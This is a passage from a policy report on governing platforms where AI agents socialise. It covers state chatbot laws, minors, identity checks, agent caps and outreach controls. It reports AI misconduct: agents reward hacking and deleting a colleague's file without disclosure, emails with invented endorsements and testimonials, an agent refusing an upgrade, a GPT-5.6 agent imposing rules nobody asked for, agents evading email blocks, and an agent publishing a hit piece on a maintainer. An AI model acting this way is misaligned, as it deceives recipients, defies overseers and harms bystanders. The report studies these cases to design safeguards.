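Disclosure is also the most consistent part of US state laws on companion bots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws require a clear notice that the user is communicating with an AI. Some require it at the start, and others require it to be repeated during long conversations. Washington's law goes furthest, requiring providers to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, including adults.

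One notice at sign-up may be enough on Social.AI, where everyone else is an AI. It isn't enough on a platform that mixes people and agents. In AI Village's open chat, messages from visitors, staff and agents appeared in the same place. Each account on such a platform needs a permanent label, and that includes the people's accounts. (On Moltbook, where people can post as agents, even a label proves little.)

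Disclosure prevents deception, but people can still react to agents socially. Participants in the Social.AI study knew that every follower was an AI, yet some felt flattered, pressured or guilty.

### Minors

US lawmakers have concentrated on children. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills that state legislators introduced this year. When Tobey and colleagues compared the 12 state laws in September, those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. Since then, California and New York have passed much stricter rules for minors.

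| Law | Whom it protects | Main demands | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone who interacts directly with an AI system | Make people aware that it is an AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| 12 state companion-chatbot laws | All users, with extra rules for minors in ten states | Disclosure; a plan for users who mention suicide or self-harm | Three in force, nine in 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law (signed 10 September 2026) | Under-18s | Check ages or protect everyone as a child; risk assessments; audits; limits on memory and time | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July |
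| New York, S9051B (signed 28 October 2026) | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked | No "unsafe" companion features, in twelve categories | 1 January 2027 in the bill text |

The definitions in these laws are broad enough to cover some agent societies, though none of the laws was written with them in mind. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how its maker markets it. It covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Social.AI's agents appear to fit that definition. Aivilization's agents, which have moods, diaries and memories of their owners, also appear to fit, unless the platform qualifies for the exception for certain video games.

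New York's definition is even wider. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a small site's summary of the bill, quotes it as covering any generative AI system with a natural-language interface "that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The bill exempts chatbots for research assistance, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so a platform whose agents will discuss anything probably couldn't use the exemption. No court or regulator has interpreted the law yet. Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave June 2027 as the starting date.

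The operator can keep minors out or design the platform for them. Keeping them out is simpler in California, where the operator then only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Character.AI, a large service for chatting with invented characters, chose this option in October 2025, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month.

Operators can't rely on a tick box to confirm that a user is an adult. California's draft standard for services on the web rejects self-declared ages but allows facial age estimation, identity documents, and cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor. In apps, the operator will mostly rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system passes on. New York accepts a self-declaration only from people who say they are minors. Its law also requires operators to offer more than one method,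 including one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the data immediately after the check.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text of Adam's Law, which shows what designing for minors involves. By default, a child's chatbot can't carry earlier conversations into new ones or send push notifications. A child can use a chatbot for up to one hour at a stretch, and up to two hours a day across all of the operator's chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit matters most for an agent society, because a child could otherwise move on to another agent every hour.

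Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering a child excessively, suggesting that the child needs to come back often, encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support, or claiming to have feelings. The adults in the Social.AI study also complained about the flattery and constant follow-ups, so an operator could reasonably turn those features off for everyone.

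Some of the rules restrict features that make these platforms interesting. Yu and colleagues recommend agents with clashing worldviews, but New York's list of unsafe features includes output that a chatbot presents as its personal opinion, and the use of anything personal that the user said in an earlier session. An operator that wants opinionated agents with long memories will therefore have to check the age of every user in New York, including adults. Aivilization would have a similar problem with young owners in California, because what they say in chat can end up in an agent's long-term memory.

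Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans are ineffective ideas copied from social media regulation, and that they cut children off from useful tools. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Checking everyone's age does reduce privacy, and nobody has studied how children fare in agent societies. But an operator doesn't have to settle this debate. Operators have little reason to check ages if people only watch, but much more if agents reply to people, remember them and follow up. In that case, a small operator without child-safety staff is probably better off admitting only adults.

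### Distress and dependence

All 12 state laws require operators to have a plan for detecting when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and for referring them to help. Oregon's law also requires operators to use clinical expertise to decide what happens if a user keeps expressing such thoughts after the referral. Under Adam's Law, an operator that sees a credible and imminent threat to a child must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

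The laws are mostly written for one person talking to one chatbot. On Social.AI, a single post can bring replies from dozens of agents, and some people post there when they are struggling. In the diary study, one participant wrote about exam stress, and another wrote about his trouble with PhD applications, hoping for support. If one agent refers the person to a crisis line while thirty others offer cheerful advice, the referral is easy to miss. The platform should therefore check each post for signs of serious risk before any agent sees it. If it finds any, it should hold back the agents' replies and show only the referral, or bring in a trained member of staff.

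Someone in distress might also write to an agent on a platform that isn't meant for conversation. AI Village needs a plan for this because its agents have public email addresses and can reply without staff approval to people who contact them first.

Dependence is harder to detect than a crisis because heavy use can be harmless. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services. Providers would have to assess how dependent users had become, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide. Two hours is an arbitrary threshold, but it is easy to apply. An operator could combine it with other signs, such as use that keeps growing or happens late at night, and respond by reducing how often the agents contact the person. At the very least, the agents shouldn't start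 conversations with people who have stopped replying.

### Private conversations and changes to the agents

Chats with agents on a public platform often aren't private, though people may assume they are, and even a private message can be passed on to others. AI Village has released more than a year of its agents' transcripts to researchers. That period overlaps with the months of open chat, so the transcripts may well include what visitors wrote. The chat was public from the start, but someone who asked an agent about a holiday in Warsaw probably wasn't thinking about a research archive. Before people send their first message, the operator should tell them who can read it, how long it will be kept, and whether researchers will get it.

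In an agent society, a person's information can also pass from one agent to another. The agents in the Cosmos Institute trial had to discuss their owners with other agents to find matches. About 4% of what people were looking for involved sensitive matters such as grief or identity, and the matching service offered an incognito mode for these. Around twenty residents also wrote their own rules for how their agents should negotiate, without anyone suggesting it. Participants could ask their usual chatbot to write down what it knew about them. They could then remove anything they didn't want to share and give the rest to their new agent, so they knew what they were handing over.

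Agents still made things up. One early tester found that the agent had invented a summary of them, and the tester had no idea where it came from. Cosmos Institute's organisers concluded that people need to be able to see what an agent believes about them, where the belief came from, and how to correct it.

Deletion on request has limits too. Under Adam's Law, if a conversation indicates that a child has seriously harmed themselves or might do so, the operator must keep the record for at least three years and can't delete the account during that time. A privacy policy that promises to delete everything immediately would be inaccurate.

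People can also get attached to agents that the operator later changes or removes. AI Village replaced agents often in its first month. When a visitor asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it wanted an upgrade, it refused and promised to do better, and on the 23rd day the staff replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Viewers of an experiment can probably accept this easily, but it is more serious for someone who has confided in an agent for months. Yu and colleagues cite research by De Freitas and co-authors in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to their closest human friend, and grieved over its loss much as they would over a friend's.

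The state laws focus on disclosure, minors and crises, so the operator largely decides what notice to give of such changes. It should announce a planned removal at least a few weeks ahead and let owners download their conversations and the agent's memory. If a new model takes over an agent's name and memory, the operator should say so, because the agent may behave differently even with the same memory. When owners create an agent, the operator should warn them that a model developer's shutdown date or an urgent safety problem may mean less notice.

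## Admitting agents that users create

An operator that lets the public add agents has to decide where the agents run, which models they may use, what owners can configure, what owners must prove, how many agents each owner may have, and when to refuse or remove one. Where the agents run comes first because the operator can enforce far more of the other decisions on agents it hosts than on agents that connect from outside, for which it mostly has to rely on what the owner says.

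Hosting costs more, though. At Aivilization's $2 per agent per month, 100,000 agents would cost $200,000 a month. Connected agents also come with the memory and tools they already use for their owners, which is probably much of Moltbook's appeal. But a new platform should probably start with hosted agents, because it can admit connected ones later, while switching from connected to hosted agents would mean expelling agents that people have already built.

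### Which models to allow

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, where an agent passes a check without doing the task properly. The test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios of ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

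The figures below for the two GPT models and the two Gemini 4 models come from the tracker, and the others come from Faisal's report on it.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
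| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be noise. Google's models appear near both ends, so an operator should approve specific models rather than whole developers.

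A low score also doesn't mean a model will be honest in every setting. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a test of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks with explicit rules. All five tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. Those models are older than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's table, and the tasks were very different. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, where someone plants text so that an agent treats it as an instruction.

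If a platform accepts any model, a minority of agents can account for most of the cheating. Suppose 90% of agents use a model that cheats 0.8% of the time and 10% use one that cheats 62.8% of the time. The average cheating rate is then 7%, and the second group does about nine-tenths of the cheating. Owners of connected agents usually pay for their own models, so many will choose cheap or free ones.

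One cheating agent may lead others to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

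This is much better evidence of bad influence than Emergence World provided, because Vaid controlled what the agents saw. However, the agents were trying to pass automated checks, which forum posts don't face, so the result matters most for platforms with contests, scores or markets.

An operator can enforce a list of approved models only if it hosts the agents. The owner of a connected agent can name one model and run another. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that a model card, a developer's description of a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model being run matches it. The operator could test each new agent with a task that has a tempting shortcut, but the owner could switch models the next day. The operator of a platform for connected agents should assume that the worst available model is already on it and limit what any one agent can do.

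### What owners may configure

In Aivilization, owners design the character and the university controls the model and the rules, which is a sensible split for any hosted platform. The riskiest thing owners supply is free text, such as a personality description, because it can end up in the agent's prompt. The operator should screen this text before the agent first runs and again after every edit. It should also check names, so that nobody can create an agent that passes for a real person or company.

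With connected agents, the operator sees none of this. Otsuka and colleagues define such an agent by its standing instructions, a persona file (OpenClaw's is called SOUL.md), its tools, and its login credentials. The owner can change all of them at any time, so the agent may be different a week after the operator admits it. The operator could ask for a hash of the instructions, a short code that changes whenever the text does, to detect edits without seeing the text. But the owner's machine computes the hash, and a dishonest owner can keep sending the old one. Limits on a connected agent work better when they apply to things that reach the platform, such as its name, its profile and how often it posts.

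### How Moltbook registered agents

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, describe a registration system based on API keys (the agents' login credentials). Linking an agent to a human was optional. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by a security company that found the site's database exposed, lists what Moltbook stored about each agent. Together they suggest a process like this:

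1. The agent's software asked Moltbook for an account.
2. Moltbook created a record and issued an API key, which the software then used to post.
3. Moltbook also issued a claim token and a verification code.
4. If the owner wanted to claim the agent, they used these to link it to themselves. Moltbook stored owners' handles on X, the social network, and their email addresses.

By the end of January 2026, a few days after launch, the site had about 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Wiz found no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. The site didn't check whether a poster was an AI, and a person could post by hand through the same interface that agents used. The optional owner check was also weak, because it showed only that someone controlled an X account, and one person can have several.

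The ratio of 88 agents per owner is an average. Most owners probably had one or two agents and a few had very many, and if linking was optional, some agents may have had no recorded owner. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was largely humans operating fleets of bots. That is probably true of the registrations, but it is less clearly true of the conversation. Chen and colleagues found that only 32,644 accounts wrote posts in the first 11 days, or about 2% of the number registered by the end of January.

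On 9 February, agents made 57,113 posts, and the site later deleted 89% of them. Most of the posts it deleted that month were spam about minting cryptocurrency tokens. Registrations still reached 2.8 million within three weeks of launch. Wiz excuses the missing safeguards because this kind of platform is so new, but human forums routinely limit sign-ups.

### What a check can prove

A check can show that an account has an accountable owner, that the owner has no other accounts, or that an AI wrote a post. Most methods establish only one of these facts.

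| What the operator wants to know | Methods | How people evade them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is accountable for the account | Confirm an email address, phone number or social media account; charge a payment card; check an identity document | Buy, steal or borrow an account; pay someone else to register |
| The owner has no other accounts | Allow one registration per phone, card or document; compare faces; use a service that always returns the same code for the same person | Collect phones and cards; recruit people who each register once |
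| An AI wrote the post | Host the agent; set puzzles that a model solves faster than a person could; have the model's developer sign its output | Let a model solve the puzzle and paste in human text; tell the agent exactly what to post |

Ownership checks can identify the wrong person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) warns about "straw principals", real people whose names are attached to agents that somebody else controls. The operator can contact the named person, who may know nothing about what the agent did.

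An operator who wants to check that participants are distinct has to count owners rather than agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can enforce one copy per identity without tying each identity to particular hardware. Distinct owners can still secretly work together, and an operator can discover this only from how their agents behave.

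Authorship is the hardest to establish. Even if the operator could be certain that a model had produced every word of a post, the owner might have dictated it, as the table notes, or told the agent what opinion to argue for. The operator of a hosted platform can check the prompt for this. For connected agents, a label such as "posted from an agent's account" is about as much as an operator can honestly claim.

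The check that deserves the most effort depends on the platform. If agents can spend money or contact strangers, the operator most needs to know who is accountable. If agents vote, or researchers study the population, duplicate owners do more damage. Authorship matters most to a platform that advertises that only AIs post there.

### Owners who are traceable but anonymous

Many people who run an agent have good reasons not to give their legal name to every platform it visits. He et al. argue that an intermediary that knows who someone is can use that knowledge against them commercially. Data also leaks. Wiz, for example, was able to reach the email addresses of agent owners on Moltbook.

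On the other hand, watching an agent closely doesn't help someone it has harmed if nobody can find the owner. He and colleagues therefore separate two things that most identity systems combine, which are tying an agent to a verified owner and revealing who the owner is. They describe a national system in China that does the former without the latter:

1. The owner proves their identity once, including a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service gives the State Information Center, a different government body, a reference number for that person but no name.
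2. The owner installs a connector on their own machine and registers each agent with the Center, which issues a credential stating that a verified owner stands behind the agent.
3. When the agent uses a service that demands accountability, it presents a proof based on the credential. The service learns that a verified owner exists, but not who it is, and keeps a record of the proof.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can compel the Center to hand over the reference number, and then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

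Neither the ministry nor the Center can identify an agent's owner on its own, because the ministry knows only the person and the Center knows only the agents.

He and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The separation is legal and organisational, with no mathematical barrier, so a state that compels both bodies to cooperate can identify anyone in the system. The Center can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed person. If an agent starts sub-agents that share its connector, they all use the same key, so a trace can't show which one acted. Registration is voluntary, so an owner with bad intentions can stay out unless platforms require it.

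There is also no evidence yet on how tracing works in practice. He and colleagues work for organisations involved in the system, and they wrote before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026.

They judge whether such a system is appropriate by asking whether owners have more to fear from companies or from the state. If companies are the greater threat, hiding names from every platform protects owners well. If the state is, the system gives the power to identify people to the party they most need protection from, and they advise against using it where courts can't restrain the authorities. The European Union's digital wallet lets owners choose whether to reveal anything. A third design would require several parties to combine cryptographic keys before anyone could trace an owner. It resists abuse better but is difficult to run across a whole country, and the state would probably appoint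 the parties anyway.

An operator can copy the basic idea on a small scale. A verification company would hold the owner's identity, the platform would hold only a code, and linking them would require a court order. A leak like Moltbook's would expose codes instead of email addresses, although the verification company would itself become an attractive target for attackers.

A person's code should be the same each time they register on one platform, but different on every other platform. The operator could then count a person's agents without being able to track that person on other platforms. The Chinese ministry's reference numbers have this property, but the credential doesn't include the number. A platform can therefore confirm that two agents each have a verified owner, but not whether they have the same owner.

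### Where identity standards stand

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources in a report dated April 2026 and found no standard that covers an agent's identity from registration to removal. They distinguish the identity of the model, the agent as its owner configured it, the particular running program, and the permissions a person has passed to it. Standards are most developed for the running program. SPIFFE, for example, gives each program a short-lived certificate, which shows that a trusted program is connecting but not what it will do.

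OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to let people sign in with an account from another service, works well when a person authorises one agent, but it doesn't cover an agent that passes its permission to another agent. MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, deliberately leaves out identity. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force is more ambitious, but its security sections were unfinished. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a concept paper without implementation guidance.

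Organisations have also been slow to treat agents as having their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% do, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

Much of this work is for companies that need to know whether an agent may use a given system. Agent societies need to know how many agents each person has and whether a model wrote a post, and Moltbook could not have used any of these standards to find out. Operators can still use OAuth for owners' logins and give each agent its own revocable key, but they have to design the rest themselves.

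### How many agents each owner may have

A cap on agents per owner makes a large fleet more expensive. If each verified owner costs an attacker *c* and the cap is *k* agents per owner, then *n* agents cost

*C* = *c* × *n*/*k*

with *n*/*k* rounded up to a whole number of owners. Chen and colleagues counted 6,926 accounts that posted on Moltbook between 10 and 16 February, so an attacker with 7,000 agents could have matched everyone else there. The table shows what 7,000 agents would cost. The three prices are assumptions chosen for illustration, not market rates.

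| Cap per owner | Owners needed | At $0.50 each (email and a social account) | At $5 each (phone number) | At $50 each (a borrowed identity document) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | $3,500 | $35,000 | $350,000 |
| 5 | 1,400 | $700 | $7,000 | $70,000 |
| 20 | 350 | $175 | $1,750 | $17,500 |
| 88 (Moltbook's average) | 80 | $40 | $400 | $4,000 |
| No cap | 1 | $0.50 | $5 | $50 |

Without a cap on agents per owner, even a strict identity check adds only $50 to the cost of the whole fleet. A cap does little if the operator can't recognise someone who registers twice, because that person then needs only another email address to count as another owner.

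Halving the cap has the same effect on an attacker as doubling the price of verification. Among honest owners, a lower cap bothers only those who want many agents, while a stricter check bothers everyone who joins. It therefore makes sense to lower the cap before demanding more documents. A cap of around five would probably suit most hobbyists, and a research group that needs fifty can apply for an exception.

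Banning owners raises the attacker's cost further. If the operator finds and bans a share *d* of the attacker's owners each month, replacing them costs *c* × *d* × *n*/*k* a month. With a cap of five, a price of $5 and half the owners banned, the attacker pays another $3,500 a month.

The formula leaves out bulk discounts on accounts and the cost of running the agents. An attacker would have needed only 770 agents to make up a tenth of the accounts posting in that February week. With a cap of five agents per owner, that would take 154 owner accounts at $5 each, so a small campaign would still be cheap at $770. The operator should also limit how many agents can register per hour from one owner or network address, so that staff have time to notice a sudden wave.

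### Refusing and removing agents

The operator should publish its grounds for refusing an agent before it opens registration. It can refuse one if the owner fails the checks or has reached the cap, or if the agent's name imitates a real person or organisation. On a hosted platform, it can also refuse instructions to do something the rules forbid.

The operator should be able to remove an agent after any change that would have led to a refusal at the start, such as a switch to an unapproved model. It should also be able to remove an agent if the owner stops answering messages, hands the agent to someone the operator hasn't checked, or has agents that pretend to be independent of one another. One bad post is a weaker reason for removal, since another agent may have planted the instruction behind it, so the operator can suspend the agent while the owner investigates.

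A ban should cover all of an owner's agents if the owner misbehaved, but the others can stay if the fault lies in one agent's model or memory. Owners should be able to appeal to a person, particularly on a hosted platform, where removal can destroy months of an agent's memory. Removing an agent doesn't settle who is liable for harm it has already done.

How quickly a removal takes effect depends on when the platform checks credentials. He and colleagues note that if a service checks on every call, a cancelled credential stops working at the next call. If it checks only when the agent logs in, the agent could keep posting until the session ends. Either way, the owner of a connected agent can try to register it again under a new name.

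## Controlling agents' contact with people outside the platform

Participants can read a platform's terms before they join, and they can leave if they dislike it. Bystanders usually learn that the platform exists only when an agent messages them, so they can't review its terms beforehand or stop the contact by leaving. They also tend to get little out of it, while the operator gets an interesting result and the agent gets closer to its goal. Too much outreach (an agent's unrequested contact with a person outside the platform) doesn't harm anyone on the platform, so the operator has to limit it deliberately.

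### The AI Village emails

AI Village's staff give every agent a Google account with email. For the first few months this hardly affected outsiders, because the agents rarely contacted anyone unless a goal required it and mostly failed when they tried. According to AI Village, the agents became good enough to reach people on their own in autumn 2025.

That October, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty, and they built a tool that tells people which benefits they may qualify for. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports that the agents emailed charities about the tool after a campaign on Reddit failed. For the next goal, which began on 3 November, they promoted a daily puzzle game to games journalists and podcast hosts.

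Four Claude agents tried to send the roughly 300 emails for these two goals over two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims, and Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* gives examples. The agents presented one charity's refusal as an endorsement, invented testimonials from teachers, and wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the puzzle game. They had also made up most of the addresses, so luckily only a few dozen emails reached anyone. More would get through once agents got better at finding real addresses.

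Most of the agents promoting the game were accurate at first and began inventing things after five to ten emails. A staff member who checked only each agent's first few emails would have missed most of the fabrications. Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were all truthful, but it sent only seven, so it may not have sent enough to start inventing things.

Tekofsky's article came out on 21 November, but the staff didn't yet restrict outreach. On 22 December they gave the agents a new goal: to do as many random acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an AI-written summary that may contain errors, says that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails on the first day and 31 on the second. The agents checked that each email had left the outbox and recorded it as a "verified"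 act. One tally had reached 157 by Christmas Day, but the summary mentions only one confirmed positive reply, from a woman who repairs cane chairs.

That day Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the Village's public logs. The agent got Pike's address with a trick that reveals the email address behind a code change on GitHub. It wrote six paragraphs of thanks over several short sessions and sent them about six minutes after reporting that it had the address, without any person looking at the email. Pike responded with a furious public post. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, also got a thank-you email and replied "Stop." Another programmer, Dan Abramov, asked the agent to tell the whole Village that spam isn't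 kindness, and to confirm that it had.

Willison argued that AI Village had drawn the wrong lesson from the autumn emails. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real problem is letting them email strangers without human review. He thinks only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. The Pike email supports his view, because its facts seem to have been right and it was still unwelcome.

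Adam Binksmith replied that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, and that they need email to attempt real-world tasks such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that the staff should probably have acted when the agents first wrote to charities. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* quotes a further line in which he calls observing how agents pursue open-ended goals "generally valuable and important". That may be true, but it benefits the operator and the public, and Pike hadn't agreed to take part.

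On 26 December the staff told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't written to them first. The agents stopped at once and began preparing contributions to open-source software instead. According to AI Digest, the staff added a second rule 37 minutes after the first, banning GitHub comments and pull requests (proposed changes to someone's code). These would have reached many of the same volunteers.

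### The approval tool

The staff later replaced the outright ban with a tool for requesting approval. Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for humans, it has to submit the recipient and the text for the staff to approve or deny. According to Binksmith, the criterion is "substantial value to the human recipient". The staff chose it because agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be, or didn't consider whether they would be useful at all.

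This is a demanding test, and the thank-you notes would presumably have failed it, but a message can pass and still make false claims. An email about a benefits tool, for example, could be valuable to a charity and still contain an invented endorsement. When the agents recruited people for an experiment in 2025, AI Village's staff had to step in to keep them from misleading recruits about payment or ethics approval. A reviewer should also check the message's claims and ask whether anyone on the staff would be willing to sign it.

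The rule exempts replies to people who wrote first and contact with AIs outside the Village. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they need limits. Someone who writes "Stop" has technically written first, but the operator should treat the message as a request that no agent contact them.

Contact with other AIs often reaches people as well. In March 2026 the staff set the goal of meeting outside agents, and within half an hour the Village's agents reported opening more than 20 issues on other projects' GitHub pages, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026). Some of those issues did not exist, but people often maintain such projects and have to read the real ones. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) describes ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, where Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments and the other 36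 writers wrote the remaining 190. Even if the comments annoyed none of the agents there, they were posted to a site that a person has to run.

Restrictions can also go too far. In the summer of 2026, the Village's GPT-5.6 agents began imposing stricter rules on themselves than the staff had asked for. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, even though the goal at the time was to reach out to other AIs.

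### Which controls hold if an agent ignores its instructions

| Control | If the agent ignores its instructions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Fails | Habits and memory can outweigh it |
| Technical block | Holds on the routes it covers | An agent with a browser can look for other routes |
| Approval of each message | Holds only if the agent can't send without it | Takes a lot of staff time |
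| List of permitted recipients | Holds if the operator's server enforces it | Doesn't check what the message contains |
| Daily limit | Holds if software outside the agent does the counting | Lets bad messages through until the agent reaches the limit |

Instructions often work, but an operator can't rely on a prompt alone. Binksmith reported that the agents accepted the December rule immediately, and Luna took its intent too far. But AI Village also found in its review of 2025 that agents' habits overrode explicit instructions over time.

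AI Village's approval tool has this weakness too. According to Binksmith, an agent has to remember to use the tool, and if the staff refuse a request, the software prompts the agent not to send the message. The agent could still send it, because it still has a working email account.

Taking that account away wouldn't be enough either. Willison at first thought the staff should have done this, then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail. An agent may not even need webmail. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published two emails from senders that described themselves as autonomous AI agents. One had full control of a rented server and reported setting up its own mail service there without a domain name, payment card or phone number. Six of its seven messages got through. The other reported that most mail providers refused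 messages from its server, so it had used a relay. Schneier accepts that the agents may not have been as autonomous as they claimed, but the method would work either way. AI Village's agents can install any software on their computers, so a block has to be on the network outside those computers.

An operator can combine the controls so that messages pass through a single gate:

1. The agent has no email account. It submits a recipient and a text to an outbox on the operator's server.
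2. The server rejects the message if the recipient has asked for no contact, or if the agent has used up its daily limit.
3. If the recipient is on the permitted list, for example because they signed up to hear from agents, the server sends the message straight away. Otherwise it waits for a member of staff.
4. After approval, the server sends exactly the text that the staff member read.

The network then has to block other mail services and webmail sites. A limit of two messages a day per agent would have held the four Claude agents to 80 attempts over ten working days instead of about 300, even if no one had reviewed the messages.

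The gate covers email but not comment boxes, contact forms or social media, which agents can reach through a browser. It would also stop AI Village's agents from doing much of what the project is meant to observe, since they have used their Google accounts to join Substack, Twitter and the merchandise service Printful. One compromise is to open a site only in the weeks when the agents need it for their goal. A nearly sealed platform like Aivilization can block all outside contact with almost no loss.

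### How much work approval takes

The autumn emails give a rough idea of the load. Four agents sending 300 messages in ten working days would make 30 requests a day, or 7.5 each. If a reviewer needs three minutes per request, that is an hour and a half a day. In general, the hours of review per day are

*H* = *N* × *r* × *t* / 60

where *N* is the number of agents, *r* is the number of requests each makes per day, and *t* is the minutes per request. The table keeps *r* at 7.5 and *t* at 3, and assumes that reviewers work eight hours a day.

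| Agents | Requests a day | Hours of review a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 27 (AI Village in August 2026) | about 203 | about 10 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 7,500 | 375 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 75,000 | 3,750 | 469 |

The assumed three minutes per request is probably too low. Reading an email takes less than that, but finding out whether a charity endorsed a tool takes longer. At ten minutes per request, 10,000 agents would need 12,500 hours of review a day. But the autumn rate comes from goals that practically required promotion, and agents with other goals would make fewer requests. The rate also varies a lot between agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 31 emails on one day in December, which would have taken one reviewer 93 minutes at three minutes each, slightly more than the requests of all four agents would have taken on an average autumn day.

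If each recipient spent a minute on a thank-you email, 157 of them would take up less than three hours of strangers' time in total, so Binksmith was right that little time was wasted. But 10,000 agents writing at the autumn rate would take up 1,250 hours every day.

Reducing the number of requests helps more than reviewing them faster. If each agent could make one request a week, 10,000 agents would make 2,000 requests per working day. At three minutes each, those would take 100 hours to review, which is a day's work for 12 to 13 reviewers. Software could first reject messages that are near-copies of earlier ones or that have addresses the agent can't show a source for. If that removed 80% of the requests, 20 hours of review would remain. An AI reviewer that sees only the email is less useful for checking claims, because a made-up endorsement looks much like a real one.

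A platform with thousands of agents should therefore block outreach by default and allow it only for particular agents and purposes. It could also ask each owner to approve their own agent's messages. At the autumn rate, that would take an owner with one agent about 22 minutes a day. This is manageable for owners who care what their agent sends, but some don't care.

### An attack with no operator in between

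Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request with a small performance improvement, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the project requires a human to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and linked to the post in the discussion of its code.

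The agent's owner came forward anonymously about a week later and described the project as a social experiment. The owner said they had supervised the agent very little and sent it replies of five to ten words. When it reported comments on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They hadn't read the post before it went up, and when the agent reported the backlash, they told it to act more professionally. Shambaugh notes that the owner kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

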